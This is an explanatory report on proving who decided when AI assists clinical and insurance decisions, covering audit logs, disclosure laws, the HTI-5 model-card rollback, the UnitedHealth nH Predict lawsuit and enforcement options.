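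The minimum log does not include model versions and inputs because they don't help show whether a clinician or the AI made the decision. A hospital should still keep them, since without them nobody can explain why the AI proposed a particular dose.

The written reason is useful but weaker evidence than the first judgment, because the oncologist wrote it after seeing the draft. A menu with "I agree with the AI" as its first option would be worse, since busy clinicians would soon select it automatically. Asking for a reason only when the first judgment and the final decision differ may be better, and it also saves time.

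### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU AI Act has the most explicit logging rules, although its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. In *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) say that Article 26 requires hospitals to keep the logs. Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

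A hospital could comply with these rules and still be unable to show who decided, for three reasons:

- **The logs may be gone.** The Act sets a general minimum of six months, and patients often sue later than that.
- **The vendor may hold them.** A hospital has to keep logs only to the extent that they are under its control. The provider has a separate duty to keep those that it controls.
- **They may not name the clinician.** The Act expressly requires logs to identify the people who verified a result only for certain systems that recognize people remotely, such as by their faces.

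In the United States, the security rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires hospitals and insurers to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic patient information. It doesn't explicitly require them to keep an AI's output or a clinician's first judgment. California's SB 1120 lets regulators inspect insurers' software but doesn't require a log of each decision. Utah's agreement with Doctronic requires a log of every decision point, but it binds only that company.

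Public Citizen wants medical boards to require records that include the AI's recommendation and how the clinician responded. This would be a large improvement, but the recorded response might be only the word "accepted". A board that adopts the proposal should therefore also ask for the clinician's judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation, at least in a random sample of cases.

### Cost, privacy and staff surveillance

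Noori and colleagues estimate that a full MedLog system could produce gigabytes to terabytes of data per hospital each day. At 10 kilobytes per decision, the minimum log would add only about 100 megabytes a day, or 37 gigabytes a year, in a hospital with 10,000 AI-supported decisions a day. Recording first judgments is probably a bigger burden than storage because it takes clinicians' time.

The logs create another store of sensitive information. Noori and colleagues recommend giving them the same protections as the EHR, and suggest storing pointers to patient data instead of copies. They suggest leaving AI outputs that influence care in the EHR and keeping the log itself outside the legal medical record. That limits exposure, but a patient who requests her medical record might not receive the log. Noori and colleagues also propose including AI records in the health data that patients can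 download, so a hospital would have to decide which parts to release.

Clinicians have good reason to worry about surveillance. In the sample log, the oncologist took 68 seconds to sign after seeing the draft, and a manager could use that time to rank her against her colleagues. If staff expect this, they may enter vague first judgments that can never look wrong, such as "dose per protocol". Noori and colleagues recommend governing bodies with strong clinician representation. A hospital could also limit managers to department-wide figures, open an individual's entries only for a defined investigation, and record who views them. These rules need to be in place before the first entry, because staff are unlikely to trust promises managers make after a dispute has begun.

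### Lawsuits, vendors and tampering

Such a log could help a physician by showing that she chose the same dose before seeing the AI's draft. Without it, she has only her signature to rely on. Hospital lawyers may still prefer not to have a log, because an entry showing that a physician signed four seconds after the draft appeared would help a patient's lawyer.

This argument won't persuade an organization that expects its logs to make it look bad. In the Cigna case, three patients couldn't sue over PxDx because they had no evidence that Cigna had used it on their claims, so missing records can protect a defendant. Voluntary logs are therefore likely to be poorest in the cases where investigators most need them, which is a strong argument for making logging compulsory. A hospital that keeps logs must be able to suspend automatic deletion, because US courts can penalize a party that fails to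 preserve relevant electronic records once it expects a lawsuit.

Vendors also object that detailed logs of inputs and outputs could help a competitor imitate a model or reconstruct its instructions. Noori and colleagues suggest contracts that prohibit reverse engineering. Several of these researchers work for Google DeepMind, Microsoft or the EHR company Epic, so the proposal has some support within the industry.

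A hospital can also keep its own log by routing requests through a gateway, software that sits between the EHR and the model and records what passes in each direction. This doesn't require changing the model, but it misses any AI that runs entirely on the vendor's servers. For those tools, the hospital needs a contract that requires the vendor to provide the logs in a usable format and give notice when it replaces the model.

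Whoever holds the log may be tempted to alter it. ClinGuard makes changes easier to detect by including in each entry a hash, which is a short code calculated from the contents of the previous entry. If someone changes Monday's dose from 100 mg to 75 mg, the hash of that entry no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. In the bench tests, checking a chain of 100,000 entries took less than a second.

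An administrator with enough access could still delete the newest entries, or replace both the log and the software that checks it. Wu and colleagues therefore require the hospital to send the latest code regularly to an outside witness and to keep the log in storage that nobody can overwrite. These measures protect entries after the software writes them, but they can't prove that an entry was true, because the chain would also preserve a "first judgment" that a nurse typed in for a busy physician.

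### AI that no hospital log records

A physician can describe a case to a chatbot on her own phone, read the answer and type it into the EHR. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that MedLog would not capture this. Such use may be common, since most insurers in the survey Rosanes reported knew of unauthorized AI use by their staff. An empty AI use log therefore doesn't prove that nobody used AI.

The best evidence in the sample log is also weaker than it looks, because the oncologist's 75 mg may have come from a chatbot she consulted at 10:04. If so, the apparently independent agreement is between two AI systems.

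Hospitals can detect some of clinicians' chatbot use. Network logs may show that a work computer connected to a chatbot's website, but they usually don't show what the clinician asked, and they don't cover phones on a mobile network. Some EHRs record when a user pastes a block of text, but the text could have come from a chatbot or from the clinician's own template. The clinician's chatbot account may hold the whole conversation, but the hospital would normally need the clinician's cooperation or a court order to get it.

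Asking clinicians is simpler. A hospital can add a question to the signing screen about whether the clinician used any other AI tool, and promise not to punish honest answers. It can also offer an approved tool that is as convenient as a chatbot on the clinician's phone. A ban without an alternative may only make clinicians less willing to admit what they used.

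## Disclosing AI's part to patients, clinicians and regulators

An AI use log helps only the people who can see it, and they need different information from it. A patient needs to know what the software did in her case, what a person checked, and whom to ask about it. A clinician needs to know what data a tool used and how well it works on similar patients before relying on it. A regulator needs a list of the tools in use, the people who may act on their output, and how often reviewers change that output. Most of the rules below require much less.

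### Notices to patients

California's AB 3030, in force since January 1, 2025, applies when a hospital, clinic or licensed provider uses generative AI to create electronic or telephone messages about a patient's health. According to Hooper Lundy's *The AI Landscape* (2024), each message must carry a disclaimer that generative AI created it and give clear instructions for reaching a health care provider. The disclaimer must stay on the screen throughout an online chat, and the patient must hear it at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about scheduling and billing are exempt.

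AI-drafted messages that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" are also exempt from the disclaimer requirement. If one arrives without a disclaimer, a professional should therefore have checked it. But the patient can't tell it from a message her doctor wrote, or from one a nurse approved without reading.

The clinic may not be able to tell whether a nurse read a reply either. Suppose it sends 1,000 AI-drafted replies in a month. It sends 100 automatically, with the disclaimer, and nurses approve the other 900, which go out without one. The EHR audit log shows that nobody opened 20 of the 900 before they went out, and that nurses sent another 200 within three seconds of opening them. The 20 almost certainly needed a disclaimer. Some of the 200 may have been one-line replies that a nurse could read in three seconds. For the remaining 680, the log shows only that someone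 had time to read them.

The exemption also gives clinics a reason to claim more review than they do, since one click removes a disclaimer that patients may dislike. Providers can also miss errors in messages they do read, as most of the physicians did in Biro and colleagues' test of faulty drafts that would have qualified for the exemption.

When a clinic sends an AI-drafted message without the disclaimer, it implicitly claims that a licensed provider read the message. An investigator can therefore take the vendor's list of AI drafts, remove those sent with a disclaimer, and ask the clinic who read each of the others.

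The American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) explains that Texas's SB 1188 lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment if they disclose this to their patients and review the records that AI helped to create. HB 149, also in Texas, requires disclosure when a health care service or treatment involves an AI system. A Texas oncologist who used AI to draft a treatment plan would have to disclose it even if she had checked every line. As the association describes these laws, however, she wouldn't have to reveal what dose the AI proposed or whether she had a different one in mind.

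Utah's 2024 law required licensed professionals to disclose prominently when a patient was interacting with generative AI. In 2025 the legislature narrowed this to "high-risk" interactions, in which the AI collects personal information, such as health details, and gives personalized advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a medical or other personal decision. A patient who describes a rash to a clinic's chatbot would get a notice, but probably not if the doctor describes the rash to the chatbot instead, because only the doctor interacts with it.

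The Utah law has a difficulty similar to California's. McDermott Will & Emery's *How the Utah Artificial Intelligence Policy Act Impacts Health Professionals* quotes the 2024 definition of generative AI, which covers systems that produce output "with limited or no human oversight". A clinic could argue that its chatbot falls outside the law because a nurse watches the conversations, and an investigator would then have to find out how closely she watches. The law firm adds that the 2024 Act let professionals decide how much detail to give and did not make clear whether one notice per patient was enough.

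Illinois comes closest to requiring real consent, but only in therapy. If a therapist records or transcribes a session and uses AI to support the work, the client must first receive written notice of the AI and its specific purpose, and must agree. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. Because the clause covers only recorded or transcribed sessions, a therapist who types her own notes into an AI tool and asks for a draft treatment plan appears not to need consent under it, even though the AI has more influence on the client's care than a transcription tool would.

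| State | What triggers the notice | Effect of human review | What the oncologist's patient would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | An AI-written message about the patient's health | Removes the duty | Nothing, if a provider reviewed the message |
| Texas | AI in diagnosis or treatment | None; the practitioner must also disclose | That the oncologist used AI |
| Utah | A high-risk interaction between the patient and generative AI | Possibly removes the duty, through the definition of generative AI | Probably nothing |
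| Illinois | AI support for a recorded or transcribed therapy session | None | Nothing, because the law covers only therapy |

### What insurers must disclose

A patient whose insurer refuses to pay has a practical reason to want disclosure. The three patients who couldn't sue over PxDx could have learned from a line in their denial letters whether Cigna had used it on their claims.

Few states require such a line. Nebraska's LB 77 makes insurers disclose that they use AI in utilization review, according to the American Medical Association, but a general disclosure doesn't show how any particular request was decided. Maryland's HB 820 requires insurers to report every quarter, to the state's Insurance Commissioner rather than to patients, whether they used AI or other software in making adverse decisions. A "yes" could mean anything from sorting the requests by date to recommending the denial.

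Georgia's new law requires human review before a denial and bars AI from overriding the judgment of the clinical peer who takes part in that review. But the law does not require insurers to disclose AI use to members or providers, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026), which gives the bill's number as SB 444. Patients there will have a right to a human judgment but no routine way of learning that AI was involved.

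The California statute that SB 1120 amended already required insurers to name the reviewer. An insurer that denies, delays or modifies care must give the treating provider, in writing, the name and telephone number of the professional responsible. The telephone number is more useful than the name because a surgeon can call and ask what the reviewer made of the patient's scan, and a reviewer who has never seen the file will have trouble answering. If the surgeon writes down the answer and the date that week, the note will be better evidence than anyone's memory two years later.

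### What clinicians and hospitals can learn about a tool

Hospitals need federally certified record software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programs. Since January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to make 31 facts about that tool available to its users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists these facts, which include who built the tool, who paid for it, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs, and how the developer will monitor it. People in the industry call this list a model card.

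A model card describes a tool rather than individual decisions made with it, so it could not have shown the oncologist that her patient's summary lacked a dose reduction. But it can help an investigator judge whether a clinician had a fair chance of questioning an output. If the developer states in the card that it never tested a sepsis score on children, the investigator can ask whether the pediatrician who followed the score knew that.

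A federal rule called HTI-5 will remove this requirement on December 28, 2026, a date that GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* confirms. The rule comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification program. The rule also ends developers' duty under that program to manage the risks of their predictive tools. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers and support innovation.

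ONC's main argument is that hardly anyone reads the cards. Developers had told the office that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to read them. In its proposal (Federal Register, 2025), ONC wrote that it had no publicly available evidence of "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" ever consulting one. That lack of evidence supports the argument less than it seems to, because the cards were less than a year old and hospitals have no duty to publish how often they look at them.

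Supporters of model cards can't show much benefit either. ONC once forecast that requiring the cards would save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone, by leading hospitals to choose more sensitive models. It has since found no research showing that the cards improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI.

ONC's argument about unequal treatment is stronger. The requirement applied to makers of certified record systems, but not to other technology companies with similar products. Since most hospitals also use AI outside the EHR, the cards could not have covered all the AI in use. That could equally be a reason to extend the requirement, but ONC acknowledged that it lacks the authority to treat all such products alike.

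ONC also argues that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. But the FDA doesn't regulate much of the decision support inside record systems. Nonalgorithmic concludes that only the discrimination rule will remain at the federal level for those tools.

A large majority of public comments opposed removing the cards. Some made what seems to be the best argument for keeping them, that their main readers were always the hospital staff who buy AI and check its safety, rather than clinicians at the bedside. The California Attorney General (2026) argued that the cards can reveal a tool's potential for biased or incorrect conclusions, for example by showing what kinds of patients the training data reflected. AMIA (2026), the medical informatics association, thought the proposed cuts to certification, including the AI-specific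 parts, went further than it had recommended.

Vendors may keep publishing the cards voluntarily, at least for a while. According to TechTarget, WEDI, a health information industry group that opposed the change, expects developers to start dropping older features as their products evolve and certification no longer requires them. The government's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings doesn't show what the cards cost, because it covers the whole rule, which removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

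Hospitals should save copies of their current cards before December 28. An investigator looking into a decision from 2025 or 2026 may need the card for the version then in use, and the vendor may no longer have it. For later versions, Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every model update.

ONC had also proposed dropping the certification criteria for audit reports and tamper-resistant audit records, which would have made the rule much worse for investigators because much of the evidence about review times depends on these records. Pennic reports that the final rule kept the basic privacy and security requirements, and these appear to include the audit criteria.

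### Utah's six questions for hospitals

Utah's draft law on clinical AI would move in the other direction. As Nonalgorithmic describes it, a hospital would have to find out how a predictive tool was built and how it performs before deploying it. The hospital would also have to answer six questions in writing for every AI tool it runs. The answers below are invented, for the tool that drafts chemotherapy doses:

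| Question | A useful answer |
|---|---|
| Which version is running? | Version 5.2, since October 14 |
| Which of the draft's three classes is it in? | Assistive: nothing happens until an oncologist approves the plan |
| Which patients does the hospital use it on? | Adults receiving chemotherapy, except those on dialysis |
| Who may act on its output, and when must a clinician review or overrule it? | Oncologists only, who must compare every drafted dose with the original orders before signing |
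| Who hears about it when the tool fails? | The chief pharmacist and the vendor, within a day |
| Who answers the lawyer's letter? | The hospital's general counsel |

The state would enforce the requirement through the hospital's license. The hospital also couldn't make anyone use a tool as a condition of employment, which would partly protect a physician who prefers to work out doses alone.

The fourth answer would help an investigator most because it gives a standard to check the audit log against. An oncologist who never opened the original orders would have broken the hospital's written rule.

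The answers can go out of date without anyone noticing. In the earlier example, a sepsis alert gradually began to order treatment, so a hospital that described it as "assistive" in January would have been wrong by December. Regulators should ask hospitals to date their answers and to answer again whenever they change the software, its thresholds or the number of patients per clinician.

None of the six questions covers how often clinicians change what the tool proposes. Figures from WISeR, a Medicare pilot of AI-assisted prior authorization in six states, show why a regulator would want to know. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and review by human clinicians raised the share to 84%. If the reviewers left the AI's approvals alone, they approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not approved, or 58%, so they plainly did more than confirm its answers. The figures don't show how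 the reviewers handled the other 16 of every 100 requests, and they may have deferred to the AI on some of those.

Nonalgorithmic reports that the public learned these numbers only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. Utah could add a seventh question to its draft to get the same figures from every hospital, along with the time clinicians had for each review.

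### How patients respond

There is little evidence about how disclosure affects patients. *Clinicians Need More Clarity on Ethical Obligations with AI* (Kusterbeck, 2025) quotes Meghan Hurley, a bioethics researcher at Baylor College of Medicine, who says studies show that patients prefer human doctors to AI systems, or want a human in the loop if their doctors use AI. That preference doesn't predict how a patient will react to an AI disclosure at the bottom of a message. Hurley adds that some patients may not want to know about AI, and that researchers need to ask them.

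In a study published in JAMA Network Open in 2025, Cavalier and colleagues showed more than 1,400 members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system replies to hypothetical messages about a refill, a side effect and a possible cancer. Participants tended to prefer the replies that AI had written, which were longer and more detailed. They were slightly less satisfied when told that AI was the author, though most were satisfied whichever author was named.

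The small drop in satisfaction suggests that clinics risk little by disclosing AI's part. But satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a notice serves its purpose. The experiment didn't test whether patients who know about the AI are more likely to catch a mistake, ask for a second opinion or appeal a denial, the effects that would matter most to someone given the wrong dose.

### Two notices about the same decision

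The usual objection to AI notices is that they are too general to be useful. Suppose a hospital gives every patient the same form saying that it uses AI. One patient's doctor used AI to edit a letter, and another's used it to choose a cancer drug. Neither patient learns from the form how AI was used in her own care.

McDermott Will & Emery also warns that many patients won't understand the technology, and that a physician who can't answer their questions about it may lose their trust. The firm adds that physicians don't normally announce every device they use, and it sees no clear reason to treat generative AI differently from an MRI scanner.

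The objection to general notices is mostly right, although such a notice at least lets a patient know there is something to ask about. The other objections are weaker against a specific notice. A patient doesn't need to understand language models to follow a statement that software proposed a dose and her doctor had already chosen the same one. Such software also differs from an MRI scanner, which doesn't propose a dose.

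A vague notice might read:

> We use artificial intelligence to support your care. A licensed professional reviews all AI-generated content.

A specific notice, based on the log of the oncologist's decision in the previous section, might read:

> On December 3, software drafted your chemotherapy plan and proposed a dose of 75 mg. It worked from a computer-written summary of your chart and your latest kidney test. Before seeing that dose, Dr. Ortiz looked at your laboratory results and earlier orders and chose 75 mg herself. She did not check the rest of the summary against your full chart. To ask about this decision or have another doctor review it, you can call 555-0100.

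The vague notice is riskier for the hospital than it looks, because its second sentence is a promise about every output, and the hospital probably can't prove it. The specific notice makes smaller claims. The hospital could use its log to check the proposed dose, the order of events and which records Dr. Ortiz opened, but it would have to take her word for how carefully she looked at them and what she left unchecked.

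If Dr. Ortiz had seen the software's dose first, the honest wording would be "Dr. Ortiz saw the software's dose before choosing one." Some patients would find that less reassuring, so a hospital might be tempted to leave it out.

Writing such notices for every use of AI would take too long, and patients would soon stop reading them. It makes more sense to reserve them for cases where AI proposed a diagnosis, a treatment or a denial, and to use a general notice for AI scribes. The software can fill in the dose and the dates, but the clinician should write the sentence about what she checked. If 50 notices from the same clinic describe the same checks in the same words, an auditor should compare them with the logs.

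## Enforcing limits on clinical AI when it is unclear who decided

A patient who knows that AI recommended her denial can't show from that alone that anyone broke the law. A regulator or the patient's lawyer must also prove that the clinician did less than the rule requires. This is hard because the clinician's signature appears to satisfy most of the rules, and the organization relying on that signature holds nearly all the evidence that could undermine it.

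### Who can bring a case

In Illinois, the state's licensing department, IDFPR, enforces the limits on AI in therapy. It can investigate violations and impose fines of up to $10,000 for each, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025). The fines would not compensate clients, and the most a clinic could owe depends on what counts as one violation. For a clinic whose therapists approve 60 AI-drafted treatment plans without reading them, the maximum is $600,000 if each plan counts separately, but $10,000 if the department treats them all as one violation.

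California's SB 1120 has two enforcers. The Department of Managed Health Care regulates health plans, and the Department of Insurance regulates disability insurers. Some Californians have coverage that neither department can do much about:

- **Medicare Advantage.** The federal agency CMS oversees these plans, and federal law displaces most state rules about them.
- **Employers that pay their workers' claims themselves.** The US Department of Labor oversees these plans under ERISA, the federal benefits law. The employer often hires an insurer to process claims, so the insurer's name on a denial letter doesn't show which regulator is responsible.

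### From complaint to proof

Few complaints will mention AI, because few states require insurers to tell patients when they use it. A regulator should therefore ask about software whenever a patient disputes a finding that care was medically unnecessary.

Suppose a Californian complains that her health plan refused to cover back surgery, and the denial letter names a physician reviewer. The investigator should first order the plan to stop deleting relevant records, then demand:

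- any record that software handled this request, and what it recommended
- the list of what the reviewer opened before signing
- every decision the same reviewer signed that day
- reviewers' targets, bonuses and disciplinary rules

In a civil case, the enforcer usually has to show that a violation is more likely than not. The same figures can be enough for a regulator but not for a patient. The reviewer described earlier signed 480 denials in a day, at least 440 of them (92%) without reading the whole file that day.

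If the files were shorter and the clinician could have read 300, she still left at least 180 unread. A regulator could act on that number without knowing which files they were. But the figures would show only a 38% chance that any one patient's file was unread, so a patient who sued would need the log for their own file. The patient would be wise to get the log even in the 92% case, since courts are often reluctant to decide against someone on statistics alone.

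The plan may answer that the software only organized the file, and the plan's own records should show whether that is true. It may also argue that the surgery was unnecessary. That wouldn't excuse breaking a rule about who must decide, but the patient might then have no loss for a court to compensate.

Her quickest remedy may not depend on who decided. California patients can ask for an independent medical review, in which outside clinicians judge whether the care is necessary. If they find that it is, the plan must cover it. But nobody has to find out how the plan reached its denial, so the practice can continue for patients who don't appeal.

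### The UnitedHealth nH Predict lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped covering his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*. Lokken's estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action that was filed in November 2023 and now names eight patients.

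The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, software from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The software compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care the patient will need after leaving the hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth denied care using the software in place of the clinicians its insurance documents had promised.

UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict is a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on September 4, UnitedHealth Group denied most of the allegations but admitted that it didn't cover the services Lokken received after the denial.

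That reply could be literally true without showing who decided. If medical directors sign every denial but almost never change the end date that the software's estimate implies, the estimate largely determines the decision.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth, finding that federal law displaced several of them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith proceed because UnitedHealth's coverage documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. As in the Cigna case, the plaintiffs are relying on the insurer's promise about who would decide.

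The complaint alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals against these denials, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denied patients, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Those 20 appeals are weak evidence about the other 9,980 denials, because patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Social media posts have turned the alleged success rate on appeal into a "90% error rate".

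Potter reports that patients won more than 80% of appeals against denied prior authorizations across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023. Reversals on that scale suggest that many denials are wrong, but they don't show whether software or a clinician made the decisions.

Internal documents from naviHealth are better evidence of who decided. According to Potter, they set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to each patient, staff had about five hours' leeway on a 20-day projection. If it applied to an average over many patients, they could depart from individual projections as long as the differences canceled out. The plaintiffs would need the full instructions to know which it was.

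### What UnitedHealth must hand over

In August 2025, UnitedHealth asked the court to divide discovery, the stage when each side must give the other its evidence. The first part would cover only whether the company had used nH Predict in place of physician medical directors for the named plaintiffs. That limit would have confined the plaintiffs mainly to a few patients' files, which are likely to contain a physician's signature. Evidence that the signature meant little would more likely be in training materials, targets and figures for thousands of patients.

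Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused the request on September 8, 2025. She found that it would cause unnecessary delays and duplicate litigation, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. Six months later, she ruled on what the company had to produce, in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026):

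| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The software | Its design goals, expected benefits, developers' names and whether it was designed to supplant physicians' decisions | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| Procedures | Policies and training for skilled nursing claims since January 2017 | Policies for types of facility where it doesn't use nH Predict |
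| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle these claims, and on projected savings | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
| Incentives | Evaluation, pay and disciplinary documents for staff who make recommendations on this care | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and government investigations of AI in these claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
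| People | Names of staff involved in ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class | Names of staff for the remaining members |

The early start date lets the plaintiffs compare the company's practices before and after it began using nH Predict in July 2019. The judge cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Because the company began using naviHealth's services and its software at the same time, we can't tell from the increase alone which of them caused it.

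Losing the source code may hurt the plaintiffs less than it seems. The code could show how the software calculated 19 days, but emails and disciplinary rules are more likely to show whether anyone felt free to approve 30. But without the software's data and rules, the plaintiffs will find it harder to test whether the estimates suited individual patients.

UnitedHealth objected to naming the developers of nH Predict, partly because it considered the idea that the software makes coverage decisions a "faulty premise". The judge held that this was an argument about the merits of the case, to be settled later, and did not decide whether it was correct. If the argument were enough to block the request, a company could avoid producing evidence about who made a decision by asserting that its clinicians did.

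In August 2026 the two sides were disputing how to measure the loss. According to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), all members overpaid because their premiums covered a review process they didn't get. If the court accepts this theory, the plaintiffs could recover damages without proving that each denial was medically wrong. They also propose a more conventional measure, based on the losses that the alleged breaches caused.

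UnitedHealth wanted to add a defense called the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from awarding damages that would effectively change a price filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that the company had known of their theory since 2023. They also cited an earlier ruling that the doctrine didn't protect a practice the company had never disclosed to the agency.

The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask for class certification. Fact discovery runs until March 2027, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, four years after the lawsuit began and more than five years after Lokken's injury.

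### What ERISA leaves a patient to recover

Lokken had a Medicare Advantage plan, but ERISA usually limits what people insured through a private employer can win. Suppose a plan wrongly refuses a $20,000 treatment and the patient becomes permanently disabled. Under ERISA, a court can order the plan to pay for the treatment, but generally not to compensate her for the disability or lost wages. Proof that software made the denial might help her win, but it wouldn't add those losses to the award.

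ERISA also overrides many state laws that relate to employers' benefit plans. Law professor Jennifer Oliva proposes a way around this in *Regulating Healthcare Coverage Algorithms in the Shadow of ERISA*, due out in 2027. Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, explains that Oliva would have states regulate the software as a product, much as the FDA regulates high-risk medical devices. The duties would fall on the software's vendor rather than the health plan, so ERISA might not override them.

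A vendor would have to validate its algorithm before any plan used it, monitor it afterwards, and disclose enough information for patients to appeal. New state offices staffed by data scientists, health researchers and civil rights lawyers would enforce these duties, and patients could also sue.

Oliva acknowledges that courts might still rule that ERISA overrides such a law. She argues that even then the law would apply to Medicare Advantage plans, state and local government plans, and employer plans that buy insurance. The only gap would be plans whose employers pay claims themselves. She answers the objection that validation would stifle innovation by saying that it should deter companies from selling clinically unsound algorithms.

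The proposal would probably prevent some bad denials, and an enforcer could apply it without reconstructing a reviewer's thinking. But a validated algorithm can still be wrong about a particular patient, and a reviewer can defer to it as readily as to an untested one. It is also less clear how a law aimed at vendors would apply to software that a health plan writes for itself.

### How the fear of a lawsuit affects the record

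Liability can also change how clinicians use AI and what they write down. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 652 adults to judge a malpractice case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. As Nonalgorithmic reports, the share who sided with the patient depended on what they learned about AI:

| What the mock jurors learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The case involved no AI | 56.3% |
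| AI had flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI had flagged the bleed, but half of its flags were false alarms | 48.8% |

A radiologist who dismisses a flag therefore seems to take a greater legal risk than one who works without AI, unless the jury learns how often the flags are wrong. This gives her a reason to follow the AI even when she doesn't trust it, and to want the hospital to record the AI's false alarms.

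In another experiment, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) varied when the radiologist read the scan. About 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read it only after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Recording a first reading could help a radiologist in court, but hospitals might then ask for hurried first readings mainly to have evidence for a jury.

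Both experiments concern a radiologist who missed something the AI had found. They don't show how jurors would treat the oncologist, who followed the AI when it was wrong. If jurors blame her less for following the AI than for overriding it, the fear of a lawsuit will encourage her to defer to it. She has a stronger reason to check the dose if they blame her equally for both.

### California's vetoed protection for overrides

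California's AB 2575 would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding decision support. It would also have limited defendants' ability to defend themselves by blaming the clinician for failing to override the AI. Without such a limit, a hospital can discourage overrides and then argue in court that the clinician should have overridden the AI.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that he objected to making the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. His message didn't discuss the limit on the defense.

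The objection is reasonable if the commissioner would have to decide whether an override was medically correct. A narrower law could avoid most of that problem by having the commissioner decide only whether the clinician honestly believed the override was right for the patient and whether the employer punished her for it. A medical board could advise when the employer says the override was reckless. Even without AB 2575, evidence that a hospital punished clinicians for overrides could help an enforcer show that the hospital broke AB 1979.

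### Presuming a violation when records are missing

A court or legislature could make missing records count against whoever should have kept them. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, finds support for this in English law. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise assessments, so the court viewed the claimant's evidence more favorably and the employer's arguments more skeptically.

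The principle has limits. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, a missing telephone log didn't count against the defendant, because there was no duty to preserve it. Berz concludes that a court should ask whether a breach of duty caused the gap in the evidence, and whether the duty was meant to protect people against such gaps. Even if the answer to both is yes, the claimant still has to prove the case, though the court may draw conclusions from weaker evidence.

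Logging duties are more valuable than they first appear, because without a duty to record a clinician's first judgment, a missing record may prove nothing. A legislature could go further than the English courts and presume that AI made a denial if the insurer can't show what its reviewer examined. The insurer could rebut that presumption with other evidence, such as the reviewer's notes from that day.

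The main objection is that such a presumption penalizes organizations for poor records rather than poor care. A rural clinic that loses a log in a computer failure could face the same presumption as an insurer that deletes one deliberately. An exception for accidental loss would help, but the enforcer would then have to investigate how each log was lost. The rule could also be useless against an organization that keeps a complete log of meaningless first judgments.

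### Limiting caseloads and auditing patterns

A limit on how many cases a reviewer may decide would be easier to enforce than a duty to think independently, because an investigator could count signatures. Utah's draft law disqualifies review by a clinician who has too many outputs to check or too little time, but it doesn't set a numerical limit.

Regulators could base a numerical threshold on how long the necessary checks take. For prescription renewals, Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) lists several, including whether the patient's condition has changed, whether laboratory tests are overdue, and whether a new drug could interact with the old one. If those checks take a qualified clinician four minutes on average, she can complete at most 120 renewals in an eight-hour day without breaks.

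A single limit on denials per reviewer, like a single minimum review time, wouldn't suit both easy and hard cases. An insurer could also comply by spreading denials among more reviewers, who could still spend seconds on each denial and the rest of the day approving requests. Counting approvals toward the limit would prevent that, but patients might wait longer for care. A limit gives reviewers time to review carefully but doesn't ensure that they do, so it works best alongside tests with planted errors.

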